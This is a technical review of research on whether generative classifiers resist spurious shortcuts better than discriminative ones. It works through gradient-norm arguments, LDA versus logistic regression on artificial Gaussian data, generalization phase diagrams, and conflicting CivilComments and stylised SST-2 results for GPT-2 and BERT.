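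### A learning signal that does not fade

Li and colleagues prefer the explanation that a generative model keeps learning from examples that a discriminative model has stopped learning from. The idea builds on *Gradient Starvation* (2020), which showed mathematically that training with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, can slow the learning of some features.

The loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The gradient with respect to the network's score for that label has size 1 − p, so it shrinks from 0.5 when p = 0.5 to 0.01 when p = 0.99. A generative language model's gradient rarely gets that small, because most words in a comment are hard to predict even given the correct label.

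To measure this, Li and colleagues computed the length of the gradient over all the model's parameters for individual CivilComments examples,

‖∇_θ L(x_i, y_i)‖₂,

where L is the loss on example i and θ stands for the parameters. They averaged this *gradient norm* separately over majority examples and over a minority group, toxic comments that mention Black people. Since the two architectures have losses on different scales, they divided each model's results by its majority average at the fifth epoch (pass through the training data).

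In the discriminative model, the majority group's gradient soon fell almost to zero. The minority group's gradient started high but eventually fell too, which is consistent with the model memorising the exceptions. In the generative model, the two groups' gradients stayed similar throughout training and rose slightly.

This is what the explanation predicts, but a generative model would probably show the same pattern even if the explanation were wrong. Suppose a model predicts the flips of a fair coin and gives heads a probability of 0.5. Every flip produces a gradient of size 0.5, but half point one way and half the other, so they cancel and the model has nothing left to learn. The average length of the individual gradients is still 0.5. A comment likewise has many details that nobody could predict, and they keep its gradient large whether or not the model is learning anything about toxicity.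 Li and colleagues note that a generative model's gradient for a single example never reaches zero, because the model could always make that example more probable.

The model trained on p(x) and p(y | x) provides a stronger objection. It also has to predict every word, so its gradients should stay large too, yet its worst-group accuracy was no better than the purely discriminative model's. A lasting gradient is therefore not enough to improve worst-group accuracy. The gradient may have to come from the relation between the words and the label, and the overall gradient norm doesn't isolate that contribution. Measuring how the gradient changes when the label is swapped would come closer to isolating it.

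The measurements also cover only Waterbirds, where the shortcut is weak. The discriminative networks made many errors on images similar to the training data, so it isn't obvious that they had stopped learning because the background was so useful.

A more convincing test would change the learning signal in a discriminative classifier and check whether the classifier becomes more robust. *Gradient Starvation* proposes one such change, spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores to discourage the network from becoming very confident. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, by Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), proposes another. They study a linear problem in which the core feature alone can classify every training example and the shortcut adds no information. Ordinary training still produces a model that relies more on the shortcut than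 on the core feature.

Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to training that favours large *margins*, meaning solutions that separate the classes as widely as possible. A shortcut can widen the separation even when the core feature already gives the right answer. They therefore designed losses that favour equal margins on all examples, and these reduced shortcut learning on several image and text tasks.

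If a different loss can make a discriminative classifier robust, modeling the input is not necessary for robustness. Generative classifiers could still be robust because they avoid the same problem, and the two explanations may well overlap. Li and colleagues' baselines all use variants of cross-entropy, so their experiments can't separate the benefit of modeling x from the benefit of avoiding that loss. Training a discriminative classifier with one of the alternative losses on the same five benchmarks would address this with little extra work.

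### Auditing what the model learned

Researchers can also inspect a generative classifier in ways that they can't inspect a ResNet. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the loss on held-out images tracked class-balanced accuracy on CelebA and rose when the Waterbirds model began to overfit, so it can help detect overfitting without group labels.

However, the loss is a poor guide to whether the model relies on shortcuts. It depends on the whole image, so it could improve because the model got better at generating lakes, even while accuracy on the worst group fell.

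Generated samples are more informative about particular features. In Li and colleagues' CelebA samples, blond men became more likely as training went on. They interpret this as a weaker association between hair colour and gender. Because all the samples started from the same noise, the change must come from the model.

The group counts for CelebA, which also appear in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), show how weak the association should be. An accurate model would generate men in 5.7% of its blond samples and 48.3% of the others. For a blond man, gender would then count against the label "blond" by a factor of

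0.483 / 0.057 ≈ 8.4.

A model can generate more blond men as it trains and still learn the full shortcut. If men made up 1% of the blond people generated by an early checkpoint and 5.7% of those generated by the last one, the model would have come to match the training data more closely, including its correlation between hair color and gender. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) argues that conditional diffusion models inevitably reproduce such correlations because they approximate the joint distribution of the training data.

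Counting the men in a larger set of samples would show how much of the correlation remains. With 2,000 blond samples, an accurate model should produce about 114 men, give or take 10. The test needs the rate of men for both labels, because classification depends on the ratio of the two rates. If men made up 20% of the blond samples and 48% of the others, the factor would fall to 2.4. If they made up the same share of both, gender alone would no longer favour either label.

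A generative classifier uses a core feature only if the feature is more probable under one label than under the other, by enough to matter relative to everything else in the image. A model might generate convincing eyes on every face, but if the eyes are equally probable under both labels, they cancel out in the comparison. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that generating a feature is enough to show that the classifier uses it.

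Good samples aren't necessary either, as Li and colleagues show with a simple construction. Take a generative classifier p(x | y) and mix it with any other distribution that ignores the label:

p̃(x | y) = λ p(x | y) + (1 − λ) p_other(x).

The second term adds the same amount for every label, so with a uniform prior the most probable label doesn't change. If λ = 0.01 and p_other produces static, 99% of samples are static, but the classifier's accuracy is unchanged.

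Changing the input is a more direct test of what a classifier uses. Waterbirds images are composites, so an experimenter can paste the same bird onto a lake and onto a forest and measure how much the difference between the two labels' scores changes. Generative and discriminative classifiers have scores on different scales, but they could be compared by the share of birds whose predicted label changes. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar test with grey backgrounds, but pasting in another real background would be a fairer test of a diffusion model, which has never been trained on birds against plain grey.

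## Using a Gaussian model to predict which classifier does better

In real photographs and comments, nobody knows exactly how informative each feature is, so it is hard to tell how much a classifier should rely on it. Li and colleagues therefore also compared a generative and a discriminative classifier on artificial data whose features they designed. Both classifiers are linear. They multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and choose a class by the sign of the total, so the weight on the shortcut feature measures how much the classifier relies on it.

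### The artificial data

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d features of three kinds:

- The core feature follows a normal distribution with mean y and variance σ², written N(y, σ²).
- The spurious feature equals yB with probability 0.9 and −yB otherwise.
- The other d − 2 features are noise. Each follows N(0, σ²_noise) and has nothing to do with the label.

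The value of σ determines how reliable the core feature is. At σ = 0.15, a rule that uses only the sign of the core feature makes about one error in 77 billion examples. At σ = 0.6, it is wrong 4.8% of the time. The shortcut alone is wrong 10% of the time, so the core feature is the better cue in both cases.

The constant B makes the shortcut larger without making it more reliable. This matters because some training methods favor features with large values. The noise features are useless for classifying new examples, but with enough of them a classifier can memorise its training set.

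The design resembles one in Sagawa and colleagues' work on overparameterization, but there the shortcut varied continuously. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) used a two-valued shortcut like this one to imitate photographs with two possible backgrounds, such as grass behind cows and sand behind camels.

### Linear discriminant analysis

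*Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) is the generative classifier in this comparison. It models each class as a normal distribution over all the features, with its own mean (μ₊ or μ₋) but a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary within a class. As Sanghavi (2025), in *Generative Models for Classification*, puts it, LDA asks which of the two distributions was more likely to have generated the new point. Because the classes share Σ, the squared terms cancel, and for balanced classes the log-odds are

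log [p(x | +1) / p(x | −1)] = wᵀx − ½ wᵀ(μ₊ + μ₋), where w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

In the artificial data, the features vary independently within each class, so LDA's weight on a feature is the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. For the core feature, this weight is 2/σ², which is 88.9 at σ = 0.15 and 5.6 at σ = 0.6. LDA thus gives a lot of weight to features that vary little within a class.

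When there is enough data to estimate Σ, B does not affect LDA's predictions. Doubling B doubles the difference between the shortcut's class means but quadruples its variance, so its weight halves and the shortcut contributes as much as before.

### Logistic regression and the maximum margin

*Logistic regression* is the discriminative classifier. It models the probability of the label directly as

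p(y | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−y wᵀx)),

and training adjusts w to minimise the sum of log(1 + exp(−y wᵀx)) over the training examples. The quantity y wᵀx is the example's *margin*. It is positive if the prediction is correct, and larger if the classifier is more confident.

Training behaves oddly when the data are *linearly separable*, meaning that some w classifies every training example correctly. Doubling such a w doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so there is no best w and the weights grow forever. Only their direction matters for the predictions. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent this direction converges to the *maximum-margin* solution, which is the w that solves

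minimise ‖w‖² subject to y wᵀx ≥ 1 for every training example.

For weights of a given length, this direction makes the smallest margin as large as possible, because an example's gradient shrinks roughly like exp(−margin). If two examples have margins of 10 and 20, the first has a gradient about 22,000 times as large as the second. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to determine the direction almost entirely.

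Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction very slowly. The distance usually falls like 1/log t after t steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. If the data are not separable, the weights stop growing and gradient descent reaches a finite minimum of the loss, as *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) describes.

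The data in Li and colleagues' main experiment have 1,026 features, so a linear classifier can separate almost any set of 1,026 examples, whatever their labels. At σ = 0.15, the core feature alone also separates much larger training sets.

### Why the maximum margin favors the shortcut

A maximum-margin classifier need not use a shortcut when the core feature already separates the classes. Nagarajan and colleagues show this in the simplest version of the problem, where the core feature is exactly y and there is no noise. The data then consist of four points at the corners of a rectangle, and the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, however strong the correlation.

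Adding noise features changes this. In a training set of 100 examples, 90 are from the majority groups and 10 from the minority groups, and each has a core feature of exactly y and 1,024 noise features of variance 0.36. Each example's noise vector has squared length about 0.36 × 1,024 ≈ 369, and any two are nearly perpendicular. The classifier can therefore memorise an example by putting weight along its noise vector, which raises that example's margin and hardly affects the other margins. Raising a margin by m this way adds about m²/369 to ‖w‖².

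Let a be the weight on the core feature and b the weight on the shortcut. The maximum-margin classifier then has to minimise approximately

a² + b² + (90 m₁² + 10 m₂²) / 369,

where m₁ = 1 − a − bB is the margin that a majority example still needs from memorisation, and m₂ = 1 − a + bB is the same for a minority example. The table shows the solutions, with accuracy on new examples drawn with σ = 0.15.

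| Shortcut | Core weight a | Shortcut's contribution bB | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.21 | – | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| B = 1 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 93% | 59% | 90% |
| B = 2 | 0.15 | 0.35 | over 99% | 15% | 91% |

The shortcut raises the margins of 90 examples at once, which leaves the classifier less to memorise. It therefore puts less weight on noise, and its average accuracy rises. Doubling B then raises average accuracy by only one point but lowers minority accuracy by 44 points, because a larger feature needs less weight to have the same effect.

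Nagarajan and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. In real image data, fitting more examples with core features requires larger weights. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by fitting the majority with the shortcut and using the core features only for the few examples left over.

A classifier can memorise its training examples even when they outnumber its features. Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features and B = 10. It fitted the training set perfectly, but was less than 40% accurate on test data where the shortcut pointed to the wrong class 90% of the time. Its test accuracy was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the training data.

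Slow convergence is another reason that logistic regression uses shortcuts. At the start of training, all examples have about the same gradient, and their average pushes the shortcut's weight up in proportion to 0.9B − 0.1B = 0.8B. The gradients then shrink as the loss falls, so undoing this early push takes a very long time. To isolate the effect, Nagarajan and colleagues took a set of images with equal numbers of majority and minority examples and repeated the majority examples until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies don't change the maximum-margin solution, but neural networks trained on the set with copies relied more on the shortcut.

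### LDA and logistic regression on the artificial data

Li and colleagues trained LDA and logistic regression on between 16 and several thousand examples and averaged over 25 random seeds. With σ = 0.15, 1,026 features and a noise variance of 0.36, the two had about the same in-distribution accuracy, but LDA was much more accurate on the minority groups, with essentially no gap between majority and minority accuracy. LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight even with 16 training examples, while logistic regression gave it significant weight until it had thousands. Logistic regression also put more weight on the noise features, consistent with the calculation above.

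Raising σ to 0.6 reversed the result. LDA was then consistently less accurate than logistic regression, both in distribution and on the worst group.

Li and colleagues interpret these results as supporting their hypothesis that generative classifiers favor the most consistently predictive features. That fits the formula for LDA's weights, but LDA loses at σ = 0.6 even though the core feature is right 95% of the time and the shortcut only 90%. For LDA to win, the core feature has to be so much more reliable than the shortcut that the shortcut hardly matters.

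It is also unclear whether LDA does well at σ = 0.15 because it models the inputs. For two classes and more examples than features, LDA's weights point in the same direction as those of ordinary least-squares regression, which predicts the label (+1 or −1) from the features without modelling the inputs. Least squares penalises margins both above and below 1, so it pushes all margins towards 1. Puli and colleagues prove that when the core feature equals y and there are fewer features than examples, any linear classifier with equal margins on all training examples gives the shortcut zero weight. A discriminative classifier with a squared loss would therefore share LDA's advantage here. Li and colleagues could have tested this by adding least squares to the comparison.

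When there are fewer examples than features, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the formula w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) can't be applied as written. A common fix is to add a tiny constant to its diagonal. The resulting classifier gives all training examples in a class almost the same score. When there are only a few noise vectors and they are nearly perpendicular, it is almost identical to the maximum-margin classifier, so it also uses the shortcut. Li and colleagues' LDA gave the shortcut so little weight that it must have handled the problem another way, but their paper gives only the formula. Its good result with 16 examples may depend more on a numerical detail than on the difference between generative and discriminative training.

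Kasa and colleagues similarly object that comparing LDA with logistic regression mixes the effect of the objective with that of the fitting procedure. LDA has an exact solution that benefits from data close to its Gaussian assumptions, whereas logistic regression finds its weights step by step. When they replaced both classifiers with neural networks of similar size, the discriminative one did better.

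### The phase diagrams

Li and colleagues then varied the size of the shortcut, B, and the variance of the noise features, and recorded which classifier was more accurate at each combination. They call the resulting maps *generalization phase diagrams*, after the diagrams that show whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas at a given temperature and pressure. Each training set had 32 examples with 1,024 features, and each diagram used a different σ. The table shows where each of the four possible outcomes occurs and which benchmarks Li and colleagues assign to it.

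| | Generative better OOD | Discriminative better OOD |
|---|---|---|
| **Generative better ID** | High noise variance (Waterbirds, FMoW) | Very rare |
| **Discriminative better ID** | Moderate noise variance and a fairly large shortcut (CelebA, CivilComments) | Low noise variance |

They place Camelyon17 on the border between the two outcomes in the left-hand column because the generative classifier had better OOD accuracy and similar ID accuracy on that dataset.

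In the worked example, noise variance matters so much to logistic regression because long noise vectors let it memorise examples with small weights. If the variance fell from 0.36 to 0.01, memorising an example would take 36 times the squared weight norm, and the maximum-margin classifier would have to rely on features that generalise. With B = 1, the ratio of the shortcut's weight to the core weight would fall from 0.73 to about 0.2, and minority accuracy would rise from 59% to nearly 100%. Li and colleagues likewise find that low noise makes overfitting harder because the noise features are too small to increase the margin by much.

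In the middle of the diagrams, there is enough noise for logistic regression to overfit somewhat, but the shortcut is large enough to keep its average accuracy high. Here logistic regression is more accurate than LDA in distribution but less accurate on the worst group. As σ increases from one diagram to the next, LDA relies more on the shortcut and the noise.

Li and colleagues point out that neither classifier is better everywhere. They add that B and the noise variance have no upper limit, and expect generative classifiers to do comparatively better as either grows. This follows for the linear classifiers they studied, since a larger B lets a maximum-margin classifier use the shortcut with a smaller weight, but makes no difference to LDA once it can estimate Σ. Whether it extends to deep networks is an open question, because the size of the inputs does affect a diffusion model. A background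 that covers more pixels contributes more to the squared error.

Li and colleagues placed each benchmark in the diagrams by looking at which classifier had won on it, so the diagrams did not predict the benchmark results. They acknowledge that B and the noise variance are hard to map onto real images or text. Almost any set of results would have fitted somewhere, because three of the four possible outcomes are common in the diagrams. A dataset's place in the table therefore describes its scores but doesn't independently explain them.

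The placement of CelebA and CivilComments in the diagram is especially doubtful. Both datasets have a rare class, so a uniform prior alone could produce the pattern used to place them. This effect can't appear in the artificial data, which have balanced classes. The diagrams also hold the shortcut's reliability fixed at 90% and vary only its size, while the real shortcuts differ greatly in how strongly they correlate with the label.

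Waterbirds would be a good dataset for testing the diagrams, because its images are composites. An experimenter could make the backgrounds fainter or more vivid, add random patterns unrelated to the label, and write down beforehand which classifier should do better on each version. If the results matched those predictions, the diagrams would be useful for choosing a classifier before training one.

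### What happens with unlimited data

Much of the analysis so far depends on small training sets. With unlimited data, the noise features drop out because their class means are equal, and the rest of the problem is simple enough to solve by hand. The core feature and the shortcut are independent within each class, so their contributions to the log-odds add up. The exact log-odds are

log [p(+1 | x) / p(−1 | x)] = 2x_core/σ² ± log 9,

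with a plus sign if the shortcut is +B and a minus sign if it is −B. The shortcut takes the value +B nine times as often in the positive class as in the negative class, so it is worth log 9 ≈ 2.2 whatever the size of B.

LDA gets the core feature right but treats the shortcut as normally distributed. In the positive class, the shortcut has a mean of 0.9B − 0.1B = 0.8B and a variance of B² − (0.8B)² = 0.36B², which gives a standard deviation of 0.6B. In the negative class, the mean is −0.8B. A value of +B is then only a third of a standard deviation from the positive mean, but three standard deviations from the negative mean. Under these two normal distributions, the log-odds from the shortcut are

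½ (3² − (1/3)²) ≈ 4.4.

LDA therefore counts the shortcut as evidence of about 85 to 1, when it is really worth 9 to 1.

At σ = 0.6, the core feature contributes 5.6 × x_core. For a minority example from the positive class, whose shortcut points to the negative class, the exact posterior is correct if x_core is above 2.2/5.6 ≈ 0.40, but LDA is correct only if x_core is above 4.4/5.6 = 0.80. Since x_core has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, many of these examples fall below 0.80. The table compares both classifiers with a rule that uses only the core feature.

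| Classifier, σ = 0.6 | Majority error | Minority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Exact posterior | 1.0% | 15.7% | 2.5% |
| LDA | 0.1% | 36.9% | 3.8% |

At σ = 0.15, the core feature contributes 88.9 × x_core to the log-odds, so the thresholds are only 0.025 and 0.05. Both are more than six standard deviations below the mean, so each classifier's error rate is below one in a billion, even on minority examples. The shortcut influences the log-odds as much as before, but the core feature almost always outweighs it.

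Logistic regression can represent the exact posterior here, because a two-valued shortcut contributes linearly to the log-odds. With unlimited data it would learn that posterior, whereas LDA would not, because it models the shortcut incorrectly. This agrees with Li and colleagues' result at σ = 0.6, where logistic regression did better both in distribution and on the worst group. But an argument that assumes unlimited data can't fully explain that result, since their experiments used at most a few thousand examples and more than a thousand features.

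LDA's error also grows quickly with the strength of the shortcut. For a shortcut that is right 60% of the time, LDA adds 0.42 to the log-odds and the exact posterior adds 0.41. At 95%, as in Waterbirds, LDA would add 9.5 instead of 2.9. It would treat odds of 19 to 1 as about 13,000 to 1. In this case, modeling the whole input makes a classifier rely far more on the shortcut than it should.

A generative classifier with the right model would avoid this mistake. It would learn that the shortcut takes one value 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, add log 9, and get the same posterior as logistic regression. Both classifiers would misclassify about 16% of minority examples, more than three times as many as the core-only rule.

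A classifier must make those errors to have the lowest possible average error on data like the training set. Nagarajan and colleagues note that when the core feature is imperfect, the shortcut provides information that the core feature can't, so a classifier that maximises accuracy has to use it. But Puli and colleagues point out that if the core feature determines the label completely, the exact posterior depends on that feature alone. They consider recognising birds and hair colour to be tasks of this kind. However, some Waterbirds labels are wrong, and a blurred or badly lit portrait may not show clearly whether someone is blond, so the shortcut remains informative in such cases.

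Nothing in the training data indicates that the shortcut should be ignored, so even a perfect model uses it whenever it is informative. As with the ideal Waterbirds classifiers described earlier, any advantage of generative classifiers must come from how they learn from limited data, including which features they rely on when many solutions fit the training set.

This agrees with older theory. According to *Generative or Discriminative?* by Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, early work on simple linear classifiers found that generative ones need fewer examples than discriminative ones but have a higher error once data are plentiful. A generative advantage on the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds might therefore shrink or reverse with a much larger training set.

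Diffusion and language models don't assume that a background or a word follows a normal distribution, so they need not overcount a shortcut the way LDA does. But they are imperfect too, and a diffusion classifier's score is not a true log-probability. An error in how the model represents the background could make the shortcut count for too much or too little. An experimenter could measure this by fitting the scale of the scores on validation data, then doing the background swap suggested earlier for Waterbirds. Moving a bird from land to water should raise the log-odds of "waterbird" by 2 log 19 ≈ 5.9, because the background's contribution goes from −log 19 to +log 19.

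## Text classification: conflicting results on shortcuts

Li and colleagues' evidence on text comes from a single dataset, CivilComments. Kasa and colleagues found the opposite on that dataset. In a paper for an ICML 2026 workshop, they report that generative classifiers had lower worst-group accuracy than discriminative ones on artificial data, rewritten movie reviews and CivilComments. They conclude that modeling the whole input does not protect a classifier from shortcuts and can make things worse when the shortcut is strong and easy to learn.

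### Neural networks on artificial data

The artificial data have the same structure as Li and colleagues' Gaussian data, with a balanced label, a core feature, a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and noise features. In the artificial data, however, the shortcut varies around +μ or −μ instead of taking two exact values, so its distribution within each class has a tall peak on one side and a short peak on the other.

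The discriminative classifier is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network, with 17,410 parameters. The generative classifier is a MADE (masked autoencoder for distribution estimation) with 18,440. It models the features one at a time,

p(x | y) = Π_i p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, y),

and outputs a mean and a variance for each feature, given the label and the features before it. Bayes' rule then gives the label. The two networks have the same depth and width, and they share the optimiser, the learning rate and a stopping rule based on validation accuracy.

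This design trains both classifiers by gradient descent. It responds to Kasa and colleagues' objection that LDA and logistic regression differ in fitting procedure as well as objective.

The MLP learned a nearly straight boundary that followed the core feature. MADE's probability contours were curved and favored the majority groups, and MADE failed completely when the test data no longer contained the shortcut. The MLP had higher overall and worst-group accuracy at every amount of training data, and more data did not fully close the gap. Increasing the number of noise features from 2 to 64 brought MADE close to chance but hardly affected the MLP. Making the core feature less variable helped the MLP but made little difference to MADE.

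Kasa and colleagues then repeated the test with two transformers built on the same backbone. The discriminative one takes all the features at once and outputs a label, while the generative one processes them in order and predicts a normal distribution for each. The discriminative transformer again had consistently higher worst-group accuracy.

In both comparisons, the generative models fit a single normal distribution to a shortcut with two peaks. LDA has the same flaw, and when the peaks are narrow it treats a cue with odds of 9 to 1 as though the odds were about 85 to 1. Language models don't have this flaw, but the generative transformer in the second comparison also uses Gaussian outputs, so that comparison doesn't rule out the flaw as an explanation.

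However, this mistake explains only part of the result. The features are independent within each class, so the best possible MADE would give each feature a fixed mean and variance per class. Because the variances are the same in both classes, its decision boundary would be straight and identical to LDA's. This model would also weight the core feature more heavily as that feature became less variable. The trained MADE had curved contours and barely responded to the core feature's variance, so it must have been far from the best fit.

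The effect of the noise features also suggests poor training. If a Gaussian model estimated the mean and variance of 64 noise features separately for each class, from 1,000 examples, the estimation errors would typically shift the log-odds of a new example by about 0.7. This is far too little to reduce a classifier to chance, since the shortcut alone contributes about 4.4. If MADE was close to chance on in-distribution data, it also wasn't using the shortcut, which alone gives up to 90% accuracy there.

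Matching the number of parameters doesn't rule out a lack of capacity as the reason MADE lost, because describing every feature is harder than drawing one boundary. But Kasa and colleagues point out that MADE lost even when it had many more parameters (42,372 against 25,346 with 64 noise features). A lack of capacity is therefore unlikely, though MADE may have been trained poorly.

Running LDA on the same data would show how much of MADE's poor performance comes from training, since LDA makes the same Gaussian assumption without iterative training. Letting MADE predict a mixture of two normal distributions for each feature would remove that assumption. The experiment shows that a badly fitted density makes a bad classifier, which is a real risk in practice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the generative objective.

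Kasa and colleagues explain their results differently. They argue that a generative classifier has to model the shortcut as part of each class, which makes minority examples look improbable, whereas a discriminative classifier can ignore features it doesn't need. But an example that is improbable under both labels does no harm, because the prediction depends only on how the labels compare. Training also pushes a discriminative classifier to use the shortcut whenever doing so lowers the loss.

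### Movie reviews in two styles

The next experiment uses SST-2, a standard set of movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative. Kasa and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 to rewrite the sentences in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English while preserving the sentiment. In the 90/10 version of the training set, 90% of the positive sentences are in slang and 90% of the negative ones are in Shakespearean English. In the test set, each sentence's style is random. The four groups are the combinations of style and sentiment.

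With a 90/10 correlation in the training data, worst-group accuracy was near zero for a generative GPT-2 and about 27% for BERT, a discriminative text encoder. The gap grew steadily as the correlation rose from 50/50 to 90/10 in small, large and pretrained models.

The growing gap is the best evidence in the paper that generative text classifiers can rely more on a shortcut than discriminative ones, because only the correlation changes between training sets. The size of the gap at 90/10 is less informative, because GPT-2 did substantially worse than BERT at every correlation strength. If that includes 50/50, where style doesn't predict sentiment, part of the gap must have another cause.

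Kasa and colleagues report about 90% overall accuracy for both models at 90/10. This figure fits a test set with the same correlation as the training set, where a classifier that uses only style scores exactly 90%. It can't come from a test set with random styles, because each group would make up about a quarter of that set, and a classifier that failed on one whole group could reach 75% at most. GPT-2 was therefore close to a pure style classifier, and BERT was only somewhat better.

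GPT-2's accuracy might have collapsed in one group because the model was bad at Shakespearean English. Kasa and colleagues reply that this would hurt positive and negative Shakespearean reviews equally, but that doesn't necessarily follow. A model that can't understand a review may fall back on the label that the review's style usually had in training, which lowers accuracy only on reviews with the other label. This would still be reliance on a shortcut, but the cause would be a failure to learn sentiment, and a better language model might not have the same problem.

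### CivilComments with BERT and GPT-2

Kasa and colleagues compare BERT with a generative GPT-2 and two pseudo-generative models on CivilComments. The pseudo-generative models predict the label in one pass. One is also a GPT-2, and the other is a masked model, which reads in both directions like BERT and learns by filling in hidden words. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

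| Model | 3.3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.6 / 38.1 | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 | 93.0 / 44.8 |
| Generative GPT-2 | 88.6 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 27.1 | 90.0 / 36.7 | 88.3 / 32.8 |
| Pseudo-generative GPT-2 | 89.3 / 3.8 | 91.6 / 52.9 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 92.5 / 40.6 |
| Pseudo-generative masked model | 88.6 / 0.0 | 92.3 / 48.3 | 92.1 / 44.2 | 92.5 / 50.0 |

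The generative GPT-2 has lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every size. At the smallest size, its worst-group accuracy is zero, which Kasa and colleagues describe as complete failure on the hardest demographic subgroup.

That zero almost certainly comes from labelling nearly every comment non-toxic, not from anything to do with demographics. A program that labelled every comment non-toxic would have 88.6% average accuracy, because that is the share of non-toxic comments, and would score zero on toxic comments about any identity. Its weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class and weights the classes by size, would be 0.833. The smallest generative GPT-2 and the smallest pseudo-generative masked model both have exactly these three scores.

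This agrees with an earlier comparison from 2025, in which Kasa and colleagues trained classifiers on nine other text datasets. Their one-layer generative models performed little better than a trivial classifier, while a one-layer encoder kept improving with more data. A one-layer network may be too small to both model language and learn the label, so the first column is not evidence about shortcuts.

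The other three columns come from one random seed each. Koh and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.6 points in worst-group accuracy across ERM runs on this dataset. If that holds here, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 5 points. The generative GPT-2's deficit of 5.5 points at 120 million parameters could then easily be chance, but its deficits of 16.2 points at 30 million parameters and 12.0 points with pretrained weights are harder to attribute to chance.

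BERT and GPT-2 also differ in more than their objective. BERT can use the words on both sides of each word, while GPT-2 can use only those before it, and their pretrained versions were trained differently. Kasa and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the artificial data to establish the cause, but the problems with MADE make that support weak.

BERT's scores are also low. Pretrained BERT reached 44.8% worst-group accuracy, whereas Koh and colleagues got 56.0% from DistilBERT, a smaller pretrained model, with slightly lower average accuracy. A better BERT baseline would only widen BERT's lead over the generative GPT-2. But the gap between the two results is a warning that details of training and selection can move worst-group accuracy on this dataset by more than 10 points, even when the type of classifier stays the same.

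### Scoring the label in one pass

The most controlled comparison in the table is between the two versions of GPT-2, which share an architecture but place the label differently. Moving the label from the beginning to the end raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points at 30 million parameters, 17 points at 120 million and 8 points with pretrained weights. When Li and colleagues made the same change to their own language model, worst-group accuracy fell by 26 points, from 61.4% to 35.4%. The two papers conflict most sharply here, and differences between BERT and GPT-2 can't explain the conflict.

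Perfect models would agree whether the label came before or after the text, but imperfect ones make different errors. A comment of 75 tokens, with an average probability of 2% per token, has a log-probability of about −293. Since only 11% of comments are toxic, knowing the label can raise this by at most 0.35 on average, the label's entropy. A generative classifier computes that small difference by subtracting one large log-probability from another, so an error in any token's probability can affect the result. A pseudo-generative classifier makes a single prediction for the label, and the training loss corrects that prediction directly.

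Scoring every word can also make a classifier count the same evidence many times. Suppose each archaic word is three times as probable in Shakespearean reviews as in slang ones, and 90% of negative reviews but only 10% of positive ones are Shakespearean. A perfect language model identifies the style after a few words. It then gives further archaic words about the same probability under either label, so they barely change the odds. A model that ignored the earlier words would treat every archaic word as new evidence. The table shows the resulting odds in favor of "negative".

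| Archaic words in the review | Perfect model | Model that ignores earlier words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 8.7 to 1 | 69 to 1 |
| 10 | 9.0 to 1 | about 4,800 to 1 |

A trained GPT-2 should fall between the two columns, and even a slight tendency to count style more than once could outweigh a few words of praise. A pseudo-generative classifier is less prone to this. If it knows only that a review is Shakespearean, its loss is lowest when it gives "negative" a probability of 90%, however many archaic words there are.

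This would explain why the generative GPT-2 did so badly on the stylised reviews, where the shortcut appears in nearly every word. It doesn't predict which version should do better on CivilComments, where an identity mention may take up only one or two words. Evidence of toxicity spread over a whole comment would be overcounted too, which could help the core feature outweigh the shortcut.

Random noise affects the two versions differently again. In the 2025 comparison, Kasa and colleagues replaced or deleted random words and measured what share they could change before a classifier's weighted F1 fell by 10%. With 12 layers, the generative model tolerated the replacement of 28.9% of words and the pseudo-generative model 22.2%, but the pseudo-generative model tolerated more deletions, at 46.7% against 37.8%. A random replacement word is about equally improbable under every label, so its effect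 tends to cancel out when the classifier compares the whole text's probability under each label, whereas a shortcut is more probable under one label and doesn't cancel. Robustness to noise is therefore a poor guide to robustness to shortcuts.

### Comparing the two CivilComments experiments

The two papers use the same comments but differ in almost everything else.

| | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues |
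|---|---|---|
| Model selection | Class-balanced accuracy | Weighted F1 |
| Class prior in the generative score | Uniform | Unclear |
| Pretraining | None | None, except for a fourth, pretrained size |
| Generative model | Llama-style, 15 and 42 million parameters | GPT-2, 3.3 to 137 million parameters |
| Tuning | Learning rate, weight decay and dropout | One learning rate for all language models |
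| Identities | Those of the WILDS benchmark | Two of the eight differ |
| Average accuracy of the generative classifier | 79.8% | 90.0% at 120 million parameters |

Differences in model size and pretraining can't explain the conflict. Li and colleagues trained their 42-million-parameter model from scratch. Kasa and colleagues also trained a smaller and a larger GPT-2 model from scratch, and both had much lower worst-group accuracy.

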